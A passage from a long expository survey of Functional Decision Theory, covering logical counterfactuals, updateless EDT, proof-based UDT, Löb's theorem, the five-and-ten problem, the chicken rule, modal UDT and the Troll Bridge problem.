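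A robot could look for the dependence by experiment, but the result would vary with how it chose its actions. Suppose it plays a repeated prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Whenever it tries cooperating, the copy cooperates too. The robot might well infer that it controls the copy before it works out that the two run on separate computers, and its graph would then have the arrow that FDT needs. If each machine instead flipped its own coin to decide, their actions would no longer be correlated and the arrow would disappear. The robot would need some further reason to trust one experiment over the other.

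MacDermott and colleagues suggest *updateless EDT* as a substitute that avoids the problem. It evaluates each decision rule by the results one would expect on learning that the agent had that rule, starting from beliefs held before the agent observed anything. This requires only statistics. An agent using updateless EDT one-boxes in both versions of Newcomb's problem and cooperates with a twin. It would also refuse to pay on receiving the termite letter, because having a rule of refusing is no evidence of termites.

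They think it is "probably an adequate substitute" for FDT, since the two seem to disagree only on problems that philosophers suspect are not well defined. Their example is the smoking lesion, in which smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. FDT and CDT agents smoke, since abstaining wouldn't remove the lesion. An agent that treats its choice as evidence of whether it has the lesion may abstain.

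### Possible suppositions in place of impossible ones

Schwarz asks why the supposition has to be impossible. The agent could suppose "I am the kind of agent who one-boxes here", which is true of some possible agents and false of others. Kocurek develops this idea in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* (2024) by distinguishing two readings of "my decision function". On the first, it means the particular function the agent actually computes, which could not have returned anything else. On the second, it means whichever function the agent computes, and the agent could have computed a different one. "The number of planets might have been nine" has the same two readings, since the number eight could not have been nine, but there could have been another planet. On the second reading, FDT uses ordinary counterfactuals. Kocurek thinks this is arguably enough for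 the agent to one-box in Newcomb's problem, smoke in the lesion case and stay in Damascus.

This reading resembles the variant that Yudkowsky and Soares reject, but it can meet their objection. If the agent had used a different function, a predictor who studied the agent would have studied that function, so her forecast would have changed for ordinary reasons. The reading does worse with a twin that shares no history with the agent. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two species on different sides of the universe that arrive at the same decision theory independently. If a member of one species had used a different function, the other species would still have used its own. So the reading gives neither of them a reason to cooperate, although subjunctive dependence was meant to cover this kind of connection.

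The escape is also unavailable to an agent that is certain which function it uses and certain that it would use the same one whatever the function returned. Kocurek points out that few people are in this position, though someone might get there after years of therapy or a series of brain scans. A machine that can read its own source code is more likely to be in it, and so is Fiona, whose model contains a variable named after the function she computes. The escape therefore works less well for the artificial agents that first motivated this line of research than it does for people.

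Kocurek thinks the problem of counterpossibles is solvable for those agents, although the best solution remains open. Some philosophers add impossible worlds to the standard account, and others extend causal models to facts that could not have been otherwise. Kocurek prefers to treat an impossible supposition as a change in what words mean. The agent looks for interpretations that make the "if" part true and checks whether they also make the "then" part true.

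This helps with Schwarz's worry about probability. A logician who rejects the law of excluded middle can be less than certain of "A or not A", as she understands "not". A theorist describing her beliefs can still use the ordinary "not", and the logician's probabilities for A and its ordinary negation will add up to 1. An agent's beliefs under an impossible supposition could be coherent in the same way. But words can be reinterpreted in countless ways, and Kocurek accepts that whether a reinterpretation is reasonable depends on context. An agent would need some way to identify the reasonable ones before it could calculate anything.

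He also suggests that machines could learn which graphs bring the most utility across typical situations. If a programmer uses this method to choose the graphs before the machine runs, FDT can still be the machine's top-level procedure. If the machine itself keeps choosing graphs by their results, the rule that chooses them is tuning FDT, and FDT is no longer top-level by the definition in the first section. That rule also has to estimate how well the machine would have done with a different graph, which is another counterfactual.

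Leong, in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, proposes that the agent forget part of what it knows. If the agent and its world are fully specified, there is only one thing the agent will do, so it can't consistently imagine doing something else while it remembers everything. Suppose the boxes are transparent and the predictor is perfect. If the agent sees $1 million in box B, it can infer that it will one-box. To compare its options, it has to forget both its choice and the sight of the million, which would reveal that choice. Two consistent stories remain. In one, the agent finds the million and takes only that. In the other, it finds box B empty and leaves with $1,000. The agent one-boxes because the first story leaves it with more money.

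In each of these stories, the agent has a function f′ that returns the act in question. Leong puts f′ in place of the agent's actual function f wherever the world depends on f. The function f′ must resemble f in other respects, but he does not yet say which. One of his examples shows that it matters how much the agent forgets. Suppose that a one-boxer will later choose between $1,000 and $2,000, and a two-boxer between $0 and $10 million. If the agent forgets everything about how it chooses, it can't tell which of the later sums it would take, so neither act has a definite value. If it remembers that it maximizes utility, it may be able to infer its present choice, which it was supposed to have forgotten. To avoid both problems, Leong evaluates whole policies that cover all three choices.

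Critics reply that forgetting has so many free parameters that it barely reduces the problem. A rule for what to forget would give us logical counterfactuals, just as logical counterfactuals would give us a decision theory, but we have neither the rule nor the counterfactuals. An agent also doesn't have to forget anything to have options. A robot with a fixed list of movements can consider each of them even if it can predict which one it will make, but it has no way to work out the consequences of the ones it won't make.

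One clear advantage of the approach is that its stories describe agents that could exist. It is easier to explain why a chooser should care how such agents fare than why it should care about a contradiction. But someone still has to supply the list of things to forget, much as someone has to supply G.

### Four ways to suppose a different output

Even if the agent has a graph of logical dependence, it still needs to know what "do" means in that graph. In CDT's graph, everything downstream of an act lies in the future, so the agent hasn't observed any of it, but in a logical graph the agent may already have observed something downstream of its choice. For example, Parfit's hitchhiker may already know that it is in the city, which depends on whether its function returns "pay". When it imagines returning "don't pay", it can either keep that knowledge or set it aside, and CDT never has to answer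 the question of which to do.

The agent also has to deal with the arrows that lead into its choice. It can cut them, as CDT does, so that imagining a different choice reveals nothing about the choice's causes. Or it can keep them and treat the choice as evidence, as EDT does. Together, the two questions give four operators:

| | Keep known downstream facts | Forget downstream facts |
|---|---|---|
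| **Cut incoming links** | CDT's method applied to a logical graph. The hitchhiker doesn't pay. | A candidate for FDT. The hitchhiker pays. |
| **Keep incoming links** | EDT. The hitchhiker doesn't pay. | EDT, except that the agent sets aside what it knows about the effects of its choice. The hitchhiker pays. |

If the hitchhiker keeps its knowledge that it is in the city, it is safely there in both hypotheticals, and paying costs $1,000 for nothing. It would then pay only if it had committed itself beforehand. If it forgets that it is in the city, its chance of rescue again depends on its output, and paying has the smaller expected loss, as in the previous section. So the hitchhiker pays because it forgets, whether or not it cuts the incoming links.

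Yudkowsky and Soares's own equation cuts the links and sets aside every observation, including those the choice doesn't affect. As with the umbrella, setting those aside usually makes no difference.

It is less clear whether a forgetful agent should cut the links into the function's output or keep them. In Yudkowsky and Soares's graphs, the output has no incoming links, so intervening on it and conditioning on it give the same result as long as every output has nonzero probability. If the agent is certain what it will do, conditioning on any other output is undefined, which is also a problem for EDT.

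A richer graph could place mathematical facts upstream of the choice. For example, an agent's program might settle close calls by checking whether some enormous number is even, and a lottery might pay out if the same number is even. If the agent keeps the links into its choice, it will treat the output that goes with an even number as evidence that the lottery will pay out, and therefore as a reason to choose that output. If it cuts those links, considering an output won't change its estimate of whether the number is even. Cutting them looks right here, since choosing an output doesn't make a number even. But this is the same dispute as the one between CDT and EDT, and people who side with EDT may disagree.

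### Where the arrows might come from

All four operators assume that one logical fact can depend on another. Many people find this intuitive. If a program calls a function and doubles the result, the function's output seems to explain the program's output, not the reverse.

Supporters of the approach hope to define such relations the way statisticians define causal ones, by conditional independence. Two facts are conditionally independent given a third if, once you know the third, you can learn nothing more about one from the other. Suppose someone doesn't know what 6288 + 1048 comes to. If she sees 7336 on the Paris calculator, she learns something about the one in Tokyo. If she already knows the sum, and both calculators work, she learns nothing new about the Tokyo display from the Paris one. This suggests that both displays depend on the sum, but doesn't prove it, because a chain of dependence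 from one display through the sum to the other would produce the same pattern. Supporters expect real graphs to contain enough variables to rule out most of the wrong arrows.

Logical facts pose an extra difficulty because an agent that knows one gives it probability 1, and a variable whose value is certain doesn't correlate with anything. There are three suggestions for getting around this.

The agent could get its logical counterfactuals from its ordinary model of the world. Any agent with limited computing power has to act while it is unsure of some mathematics, so it needs probabilities for logical facts anyway, and one might derive the graph from these. For facts it already knows, the agent would have to return to an earlier state of its beliefs or erase the arguments that convinced it, and its model may not allow either.

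A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and improves them the longer it runs. It makes the return to an earlier state easier because its earlier steps supply the uncertainty that the graph requires. But the agent would still have to pick a step. The inductor's early probabilities may not yet reflect the resemblance between the predictor's model and the agent, and by a later step it may already have determined what both of them return. Different steps could therefore produce different graphs, and FDT's equation doesn't specify which to use.

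The remaining suggestion compares heuristic arguments, which make a claim plausible without proving it. Two facts depend on each other if their arguments share information or, more loosely, if having a proof of one would help you prove the other. The case for "the predictor forecasts one-boxing" consists largely of the case for "the agent one-boxes", with a few more steps about the predictor. By contrast, the argument that a calculator in Paris is pink doesn't help show that a calculator in Tokyo is pink. These relations hold even if the agent knows all the facts, so this suggestion doesn't rely on the agent's ignorance. However, sharing information is symmetrical, so patterns of independence would still have to determine the direction of each arrow. Nobody has shown that the resulting graphs would match our judgments about particular cases.

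These are research proposals. Someone who applies this version of FDT to a problem today still starts with a logical graph drawn by intuition.

### Whether there is anything to find

All of these proposals assume that there is a right graph, or at least a better one. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog denies this in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026). Suppose a predictor runs an algorithm similar but not identical to the agent's, and the agent will in fact one-box. FDT's recommendation depends on what the predictor's algorithm would return in the impossible case where the agent's returned "two-box". He thinks there is plainly no fact about this. He concludes that FDT gives no recommendation, even in Newcomb's problem, unless the correlation is perfect.

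He considers an obvious repair, which is to ask how well the agent should expect to do if it *learned* that its algorithm returned "two-box". This question has an answer, but he argues that using it turns FDT into updateless EDT. For example, a gene might correlate with two-boxing, and a predictor might look only for the gene. As in the eye-color case, an FDT agent is supposed to take both boxes. But if it learned that its algorithm returned "one-box", it would think that it probably lacked the gene and that box B was probably full. So under the repaired theory, it should one-box.

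One could try counting only the agent's expectations about other algorithms, since a gene or a lesion isn't an algorithm. Bentham's Bulldog replies with another version of the smoking lesion. An algorithm checks whether the agent has the lesion, and if so it damages the agent's health and makes it likelier to smoke. Abstaining is now evidence about what another algorithm returned, so the agent abstains after all. He concludes that FDT needs a measure of how closely two algorithms are related that ignores both irrelevant similarities, such as making the same jokes, and the correlation between their outputs. He doubts that there is one. (Whether two systems run the same algorithm at all is a further question.)

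The gene and lesion cases are weaker than they look because they don't explain how the gene or lesion and the decision function together produce the act, which is the objection Levinstein and Soares made to Murder Lesion. MacDermott and colleagues also arrive at updateless EDT, and they regard it as a reasonable position. But a defender of FDT who adopts it gives up the distinction between dependence and mere correlation, which was FDT's main claimed improvement on EDT.

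Another defence is that the theory doesn't need objective facts about counterfactuals. Decision theorists who treat probabilities as degrees of belief calculate expected utilities without thinking that there is one correct prior. The agent's counterfactuals could be subjective in the same way, and the agent could even have views about partial dependence. Suppose a predictor forecasts a Scottish agent's choice from how Scots generally choose, and a tenth of Scots two-box because of a fairy tale that also influenced this agent. If the agent imagines one-boxing, it might imagine that tenth one-boxing too, which may or may not be enough to change the forecast.

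This answers the charge that FDT recommends nothing, since it does recommend an act once the agent has a graph. It doesn't show that the choice is fully specified. Two agents with different priors can usually expect shared evidence to bring them closer together. But if one agent thinks a predictor's forecast depends on their function and another thinks it depends on a gene, a record of 99% accuracy fits both views, and the first will one-box while the second will two-box. They could settle this disagreement by finding out how the predictor makes her forecasts. If they agree about her method but disagree about how closely her algorithm's output would track theirs, nobody has described the evidence that would settle it.

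### Whether CDT has the same problem

Defenders of FDT often say that its rivals need impossible suppositions too. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, a CDT agent imagines its body acting differently while its decision function stays the same, which is a contradiction if the function determines the act. Schwarz questions whether CDT requires this. He would have thought that when we consider what would happen if an agent took one box, we also imagine its decision function returning "one-box". Such a world is possible. In his view, Lewis's, Joyce's and Brian Skyrms's versions of CDT never involve impossible suppositions, and Pearl's plausibly doesn't either.

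Bentham's Bulldog agrees with him, and adds that even if CDT did need impossible scenarios, FDT would need much more from them, because an FDT agent has to know how other algorithms would behave. A CDT agent would only have to ignore the contradiction and hold most of the world fixed.

One defender of FDT made a bolder argument for parity, from the premise that the physical world is fundamentally a mathematical structure. If so, a claim about what would happen if an atom moved differently is a claim about a different mathematical fact, and CDT implicitly relies on logical counterfactuals. But a physical model usually consists of a state and equations for how it changes. One can alter the state at a given moment and run the equations from there. This breaks the model's laws at that moment, but the result is well defined. The defender accepted this reply and withdrew the argument.

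CDT, like FDT, takes its graph as given, and its equation doesn't tell the agent how to find one. But randomized trials can test many of the arrows in CDT's graph, and there is no comparable test for the additional arrows in FDT's.

EDT doesn't need a graph, but it can't evaluate acts that the agent is certain it won't perform. An agent that can work out its own choice by logic alone is certain that it won't perform any of the alternatives. EDT's supporters could avoid this problem by showing that an agent that computes its own choices never knows them in advance, or by adopting a way of conditioning on events with probability zero. An FDT agent with a graph doesn't face this problem, but one that has to work out the consequences of each act from its own source code can run into other difficulties.

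## What happens when the agent can prove what it will do

An agent's top-level procedure is part of the world that the agent reasons about. An agent that has read its own source code may be able to work out what it will choose before it has finished choosing, and that knowledge can distort the choice. The distortion is mild when the agent only has firm expectations about itself, and more serious when it derives the consequences of its acts by logic.

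### The cosmic ray problem

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the mild case with an agent who must take either $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will strike her brain and make her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done. If she learns this has happened, she has to pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up.

Suppose Eve, the EDT agent, believes she almost always takes the $1. She then takes the $100 only when a ray has hit her, so she associates taking it with a net loss of $900. She therefore takes the $1, which confirms her belief. If she had instead believed she almost always takes the $100, she would have associated the $1 with a net loss of $999 and taken the $100, and that belief would have been correct too.

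Eve's small doubt about what she will do makes things worse, because she takes the $100 only in cases where something has gone wrong. So the usual defence of EDT, that no realistic agent is completely certain of what it will do, doesn't help here.

Fiona, the FDT agent, uses a graph in which her act depends on both her function's output and the ray. Let ε be the probability of a ray. If she sets the output to "take $100", she gets $100 with probability 1 − ε and otherwise gets $1 and a hospital bill, so her expected payoff in dollars is 100 − 1,099ε. If she sets it to "take $1", her expected payoff is 1 − 901ε. Setting it to "take $100" is better by 99 − 198ε, whatever she believes about her habits. If someone warned her that she only ever takes the $100 when a ray has hit her, she would take it anyway and prove the warning false. Carl, the CDT agent, would do the same.

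Both of them rely on a graph that someone else has drawn, with no arrow between the ray and the agent's reasoning.

### Agents that search for proofs

Soares and Fallenstein describe a way to do without the graph. Suppose that the whole environment is a program, U, which contains the agent's program, A, and computes the agent's payoff. What happens if A returns a certain output is then a mathematical question, and the agent can look for a proof of the answer. This is the idea behind *proof-based UDT*, a version of updateless decision theory. The agent searches for proofs of statements of the form

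A() = a → U() = u

which mean "if I do a, I get u", and does the act with the best payoff it finds. The arrow is the ordinary "if … then" of logic. The proofs use Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, in which one can also reason about programs.

When the agent plays against a twin, U runs A in two places. The agent can prove that it would get $1,000,000 if A returns "cooperate", because both prisoners would then cooperate, and $1,000 if A returns "defect". So it cooperates, even though no one has drawn an arrow from its function to the other prisoner. The proof has to establish that the other prisoner's program matches the agent's, regardless of how the environment stores that program.

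To make sure the search ends, theorists give the agent a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that reports whether PA proves a given statement. Nobody could build one, but the algorithm is only meant as an ideal. Later work replaces the oracle with a search for proofs of limited length. A more serious limitation is that the agent can only evaluate acts whose payoffs it can prove, which is awkward when the payoff depends on chance.

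### Löb's theorem and the five-and-ten problem

In logic, "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false. An agent that can prove it won't do something can therefore prove anything about what would follow if it did. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 shows that this can matter even before the agent has decided, because the agent may already be able to prove what it will do.

Write □φ for "PA proves φ". Löb's theorem states:

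If PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.

PA proves only truths, so □φ → φ is true for every φ, but by Löb's theorem PA can prove it only when it can also prove φ. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case where φ is "0 = 1". In that case, □φ → φ amounts to the statement that PA is consistent, so PA can prove its own consistency only if it also proves that 0 = 1.

The proof of Löb's theorem constructs a sentence ψ that is equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then φ", using the same kind of self-reference that allows a program to contain its own text. If ψ is provable, PA can check the proof, so it proves both "ψ is provable" and "if ψ is provable, then φ", and therefore φ. PA can formalize this argument, so it proves □ψ → □φ. If it also proves □φ → φ, then it proves □ψ → φ, which is equivalent to ψ. So PA proves ψ. It then also proves □ψ, and φ follows.

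The *five-and-ten problem* turns this into a bad decision. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it knows its own program and the program that pays it. The following argument, which Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, sets out formally, takes place inside PA:

1. If the agent takes the $5, it gets 5. PA proves this, and the agent finds the proof.
2. Suppose PA proves that the agent takes the $5.
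3. Then PA proves that the agent doesn't take the $10, because it can take only one bill.
4. It follows that PA proves "if the agent takes the $10, it gets 0", because the "if" part is false.
5. The agent finds this proof before any proof that the $10 pays 10, and looks no further.
6. The agent compares 5 with 0 and takes the $5.
7. So if PA proves that the agent takes the $5, then the agent takes the $5.

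Line 7 has the form □φ → φ, so by Löb's theorem, PA proves that the agent takes the $5. Since PA proves only truths, the agent does take it.

Everything the agent proved is true. "If the agent takes the $10, it gets 0" is true because the agent doesn't take the $10. "If the agent takes the $10, it gets 10" is also true and provable, but the agent proved the other statement first. Theorists call the first statement a *spurious counterfactual* because it is true for a reason unrelated to the bill's value.

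Lines 1 and 5 depend on the order of the agent's search and on the agent knowing that order. If they always held, one could swap the two bills and prove that the agent also takes the $10, a contradiction. Benson-Tilsen works out exactly when the argument succeeds for an agent that tries possible payoffs for each act one at a time and stops at the first it can prove. The agent's choice depends only on the true payoff of each act and the first payoff it tries for each.

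If ties go to the $10 bill, the theorem implies that the agent takes the $5 bill when the first payoff it tries for the $10 bill is below both 5 and the first payoff it tries for the $5 bill. Otherwise it takes the $10 bill. So an agent that tries 0 first for both bills gets $10, while one that tries 5 first for the $5 bill and 0 first for the $10 bill gets $5. Both agents follow the same instruction to take the act with the best provable payoff, so by the definition in the first section, the choice is underspecified until someone fixes the order of the search.

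Checking proofs more carefully doesn't help. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, Vladimir Slepnev describes an agent that receives a proof from a separate program and verifies it before acting. The agent gets 5 if it returns 1, and 10 if it returns anything else. The program looks for a proof of this statement: "If the agent returns 1, it gets 5, and if it doesn't, it gets at most 5." If a proof exists, the program will find it and the agent will return 1. The first half of the statement is then true because returning 1 always gives 5, and the second half is true because the agent does return 1, so its condition is false. The statement is therefore true if it is provable, and by Löb's theorem it is provable. The agent receives a valid proof, verifies it, and gets 5 instead of 10.

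Slepnev's proof searcher is designed to make the agent fail, but the same failure could happen by accident. If the world must run a long calculation before it pays out the 10, the natural proof that returning 2 is best becomes longer, while the spurious proof stays the same length because it doesn't depend on that part of the program. A designer who sensibly makes the agent look first at acts with short proofs might then get the wrong act. If the long calculation ended in a payoff of 0 instead, the agent would choose the right act for the same bad reason, and testing its behaviour would not reveal the flaw.

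### Playing chicken with the universe

As a repair, Vladimir Nesov proposed that the agent check, before it looks at payoffs, whether it can prove that it won't take any particular act. If it finds such a proof, it takes that act immediately. Theorists call this *playing chicken with the universe*, or the *chicken rule*.

If PA proved that the agent doesn't take the $10, the rule would make the agent take it, and PA would have proved something false. PA proves only truths, so no such proof exists. The agent therefore can't rule out either bill in advance, and the only payoff it can prove for the $10 is the real one. The rule prevents the spurious proofs even though it never takes effect.

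Soares and Fallenstein's algorithm has the same safeguard. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and, for each, looks for a policy that provably leads to it. If PA proved that the agent won't follow some policy, it would also prove that the policy leads to the best outcome, so the agent would follow it. Benson-Tilsen proves that, for the agents the paper studies, the only search orders that guarantee the best act, whatever the payoffs are, start with a payoff at least as high as any that is possible. These orders have the same effect as the chicken rule.

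One drawback of the rule, however, is that the agent deliberately sabotages its knowledge of itself. Benson-Tilsen adds that it isn't clear whether the agent would keep the rule if it could edit its own program, or how to adapt the rule to an agent that uses probabilities. The rule also counts as overriding the search for the best payoff under the first section's definition, so the top-level procedure is the two combined, even if PA's consistency ensures that the override never triggers.

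The rule also protects only the agent that follows it. Soares and Fallenstein consider their algorithm evaluating a program that always returns "Low", where "High", "Med" and "Low" would pay 3, 2 and 1 respectively. PA proves that this program never returns "Med", so it also proves that returning "Med" would pay 3. The algorithm may then identify "Med" as the program's best option. They wonder whether it makes sense to ask what would happen if such a program "chose" differently, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it counts as an agent.

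*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* describes a more realistic case. An agent pictures the number it is about to select only in the moment before it chooses, so someone with access to its brain scans can show that it will select the 5. The chicken rule doesn't help this observer work out what the agent would have received for selecting the 10. An agent that has to evaluate other agents' options, or learn from its own past choices, is in the same position as the observer.

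### Modal UDT and its guarantee

Provability logic makes these agents easier to study because it leaves out most of arithmetic and treats □ as a logical symbol with its own rules, including Löb's theorem. *Modal UDT* is proof-based UDT written in this logic. It searches through the outcomes from best to worst and takes the first act that provably leads to the outcome it is considering. If it finds no such act, it takes a default one. Modal UDT takes the $10 without needing a separate chicken rule.

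Modal UDT has a guarantee that FDT's equation lacks. According to *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*, modal UDT does at least as well on a problem as any rival definable in the same logic, provided that modal UDT's proof system can prove the rival's action and outcome. To see why, suppose the rival takes action i and gets outcome j. Modal UDT either stops earlier in its search, at an outcome at least as good as j, or reaches the pair (j, i), proves that i leads to j, and takes action i.

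The problem must also be *provably extensional*, meaning one can prove that any two agents who do the same act get the same outcome. Without this condition, modal UDT could not use a proof that the rival gets j by doing i to infer what modal UDT itself would get by doing i.

PA alone may be too weak to prove what the rival does. The designer can fix this by adding the assumption that PA is consistent, or that PA remains consistent with that assumption added, and so on up to a sufficient level, without needing special axioms for each problem. The level needed depends on the problem, and no single level is enough for all of them. For any version of modal UDT, one can construct a provably extensional problem that rewards agents for acting differently from that version, so it fails where a trivial program that always returns the right act succeeds. Someone or something therefore has to choose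 the level, and the choice can change what the agent does.

The guarantee covers a predictor that runs the agent's program, because the payoff then depends only on the act, but it doesn't cover a predictor that tries to prove what the agent will do. Suppose one world rewards the agent if and only if PA proves that it does a, and another rewards it if and only if PA proves that it does b. A program that always returns a succeeds in the first world and one that always returns b succeeds in the second, but no agent definable in this logic succeeds in both.

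If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so an agent that acts on proof searches in PA would get the same answers in both worlds and act the same way in both. PA can prove this about the agent. If PA also proved that the agent does a in one world and b in the other, it would have proved its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. The failure matters because the main argument for FDT is how it deals with predictors, and the predictor in Newcomb's problem may reason about the agent's program instead of running it.

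### The Troll Bridge problem

The chicken rule ensures that the agent can never rule out an act, but this may not provide sensible hypotheticals where the guarantee doesn't apply. PA can't prove its own consistency, so it can't exclude the possibility that it is inconsistent and the chicken rule takes effect. When the agent considers an act it won't in fact do, it may be considering only situations in which PA is inconsistent.

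The *Troll Bridge* problem uses this. *Troll Bridge* presents Sam Eisenstat's results as a story. An agent can cross a bridge, which is worth 10 if it gets across safely, or wade through a stream, which is worth 0. A troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, and being blown up is worth −10. In the simplest version, the troll blows it up if and only if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. PA is consistent, as far as anyone knows, so the bridge looks safe.

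Suppose the agent uses proof-based UDT. Reasoning within PA, assume that PA proves crossing leads to −10 and that the agent crosses. The agent crosses only if it has proved that crossing leads to something better. Together, the two results imply that the agent doesn't cross, so PA proves that it doesn't. But PA can also verify that the agent's search makes it cross, so PA is inconsistent. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing leads to −10. This shows, within PA, that if PA proves crossing leads to −10, then crossing leads to −10. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing leads to −10, so the agent wades through the stream.

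This agent's decision not to cross is reasonable, because it acts only on proof and can't prove that PA is consistent. But its certainty that the bridge would have blown up if it had crossed is strange. It reasons as if crossing would make arithmetic inconsistent.

One reader of *Troll Bridge* replies that the agent's reasoning is sane. If the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is safe, and therefore that its logic is consistent, which only an inconsistent logic can prove. *Troll Bridge* answers that a chess player has to work out a move's consequences without assuming that only a madman would play it. Otherwise she might avoid a good move because she thinks it mad, and think it mad only because she never plays it. The reader asks for an example from ordinary chess, and the post concedes that such cases are rare. The comparison still explains what is wrong with the agent's certainty,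 since crossing seems mad only because the agent itself refuses to cross.

### Probabilities and exploration

An agent that uses probabilities should be able to judge that the bridge is probably safe and take the risk. *Troll Bridge* considers an agent that assigns probability 0 to anything it can disprove. If it assigns probability 0 to an act, it immediately does that act, which is a version of the chicken rule. Otherwise it maximizes expected utility and doesn't cross if there is a tie. In this version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because it assigned probability 0 to crossing.

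The same argument works here. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing leads to −10. Then expected utility can't be its reason for crossing, so if it crosses, it must be because it had given crossing probability 0, and the troll blows up the bridge. So if the agent can prove that crossing leads to −10, then crossing does lead to −10. The agent can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that crossing leads to −10.

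This time the refusal is a plain mistake. Suppose being blown up is worth only −0.000001. An agent should then cross unless it thinks the bridge is more than about 99.99999% likely to explode. But this agent still refuses, because it is certain that the bridge would explode.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) shows that probabilities do help with another problem that Löb's theorem causes. An agent that insists on proof may be unable to trust a successor that uses the same logic, because it would have to prove that whatever its successor proves is true. The paper studies when an agent will preserve its own properties over time, and it sketches positive results for several versions of updateless decision theory that maximize expected utility instead of requiring proof. But trusting a successor is a different problem from evaluating one's own unchosen acts, and the agent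 at the bridge goes wrong even though it maximizes expected utility.

Another option is to let the agent learn from experience. Many learning systems *explore*, occasionally trying an act at random to see what happens. *Troll Bridge* treats this as a relative of the chicken rule. The original rule makes the agent do anything it has proved it won't do. A looser rule makes it do anything it considers sufficiently unlikely, and exploration picks acts at random. All of these keep every act possible, and exploration also provides evidence about the results. The drawback is that the agent sometimes does things it believes to be bad.

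The troll blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses to explore, because exploring is not a good reason to cross a particular bridge. An agent that reasons logically can then reconstruct the argument. If it has proved that crossing is bad, it will cross only to explore or because its logic is broken, and the bridge explodes in either case.

*Troll Bridge* also claims that a logical inductor does no better with forced exploration. Facing one bridge after another, it might cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, then discover the argument and never cross again. The post omits the proof of this version, and critics have doubted whether the argument carries over to agents with limited reasoning. If "provable" means that the agent's own search can find a proof, only finitely many proofs count, and the usual form of Löb's theorem doesn't apply. Versions of the theorem exist for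 proofs of bounded length, so the objection isn't decisive, but those versions don't by themselves show how a logical inductor would behave. The result is better supported for agents that know all the logical consequences of their beliefs.

Only an agent that can follow the argument is bound to refuse to cross. An agent that learns by trial and error and doesn't reason about itself may never learn to cross if every exploratory crossing ends in an explosion, but if it starts out optimistic enough, it will cross from the beginning and keep crossing.

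Without the chicken rule, spurious proofs can make proof-based agents take the $5. With the rule, agents facing the troll can become certain that a safe bridge would explode. Using proof length to distinguish good counterfactuals from spurious ones doesn't help either. One informal conjecture was that a consequence is genuine if it has a short proof from some supposition and the supposition has no short disproof. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* tests this with a stripped-down mathematical version of the troll problem. Act 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, while act 2 yields 5. The agent does act 1 only if PA proves that act 1 yields 10.

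If the agent does act 1, PA can verify that it does, and so PA proves that the payoff is 10. PA would then have proved its own consistency, so PA is inconsistent and the payoff is 0. This is a short proof that act 1 yields 0, but nobody would think that doing act 1 makes arithmetic inconsistent.

### Whether FDT's intervention avoids the problem

With the right graph, Fiona handles all of these cases. In the five-and-ten problem, she sets her function's output to "take the $10", follows the arrows to the payoff and gets 10. A proof that she will take the $5 makes no difference, because the "do" operator overwrites whatever she believed about her output. For the same reason, she doesn't need a chicken rule or exploration to stop her from ruling out actions in advance.

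In the Troll Bridge problem, an FDT agent needs a variable in her graph for whether Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent. If no arrow runs from her decision function to that variable, its probability is the same whether she supposes that she crosses or that she doesn't. If PA is inconsistent with probability p, crossing is worth 10 − 20p, so she crosses unless p is at least one half. The troll could change its definition of a dumb reason to fit an FDT agent, but its behavior would then have to depend on her function or her graph in some new way, and someone would have to add that dependence to the graph.

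Intervening on Fiona's function avoids the problem, but only because the graph has no arrow from that function to the consistency of PA. CDT also takes the $10 and crosses the bridge, by intervening on the act. FDT's difficulty is that it must leave out the arrow to PA's consistency while keeping the one to the twin. If Fiona worked by proof, she could prove "if my function returns 'defect', my twin defects", just as the agent in the proof-based version of Troll Bridge can prove "if my function returns 'cross', PA is inconsistent". A graph-builder that draws an arrow for every provable implication it finds would draw both.

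*Troll Bridge* compares the bridge to the smoking lesion. Inconsistency corresponds to the lesion, crossing to smoking, and the explosion to cancer. A proof-based agent refuses to cross for much the same reason that an EDT agent refuses to smoke, because it adds the act to its beliefs and works out what follows, as if it had observed itself acting. Yudkowsky and Soares offered FDT as a theory that one-boxes like EDT and smokes like CDT. If an FDT agent derived its graph from provable implications, it would no longer smoke like CDT in cases where the correlation is logical.

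A better graph-builder would need a stricter test for dependence than provability, and nobody has one that works in general. In 2021, *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* called the problem "mostly settled" apart from some mathematics, but it did not yet have a detailed theory.

If a machine still builds its own graphs by searching for proofs, the order of the search and the strength of the axioms can determine, before the machine applies FDT's equation, whether it takes the $5 or the $10. If a rule in the machine set that order and strength according to the acts they led to, it would be tuning FDT, just as a rule that chose graphs by their results would be.

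A programmer could supply the graph instead, but then the agent would not be discovering its own copies, which was the main attraction of proof search. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a graph-based agent needs some way to recognize its algorithm in an opponent whose program is written in another language or deliberately obscured. Someone has to decide that Fiona's twin computes her function before they can draw an arrow from that function to the twin.

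## Which computations count as the agent's own

When an FDT agent imagines a different act, Yudkowsky and Soares want it to change "all and only" the things that depend on its function's output, but they leave open how it should find them. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, this looks easy because the problem states that both prisoners reason in the same way, but for most processes the agent is given no such information.

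A correspondent in MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) suggests that FDT may be mainly a way of formalizing problems. On this view, people get Newcomb-like problems wrong because they fail to formalize problems that contain a good predictor, not because they have a bad decision theory. Once someone formalizes such a problem correctly, standard methods give the right answer. If that is right, the formalization largely determines the choice before anyone applies the decision equation.

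### The two calculators

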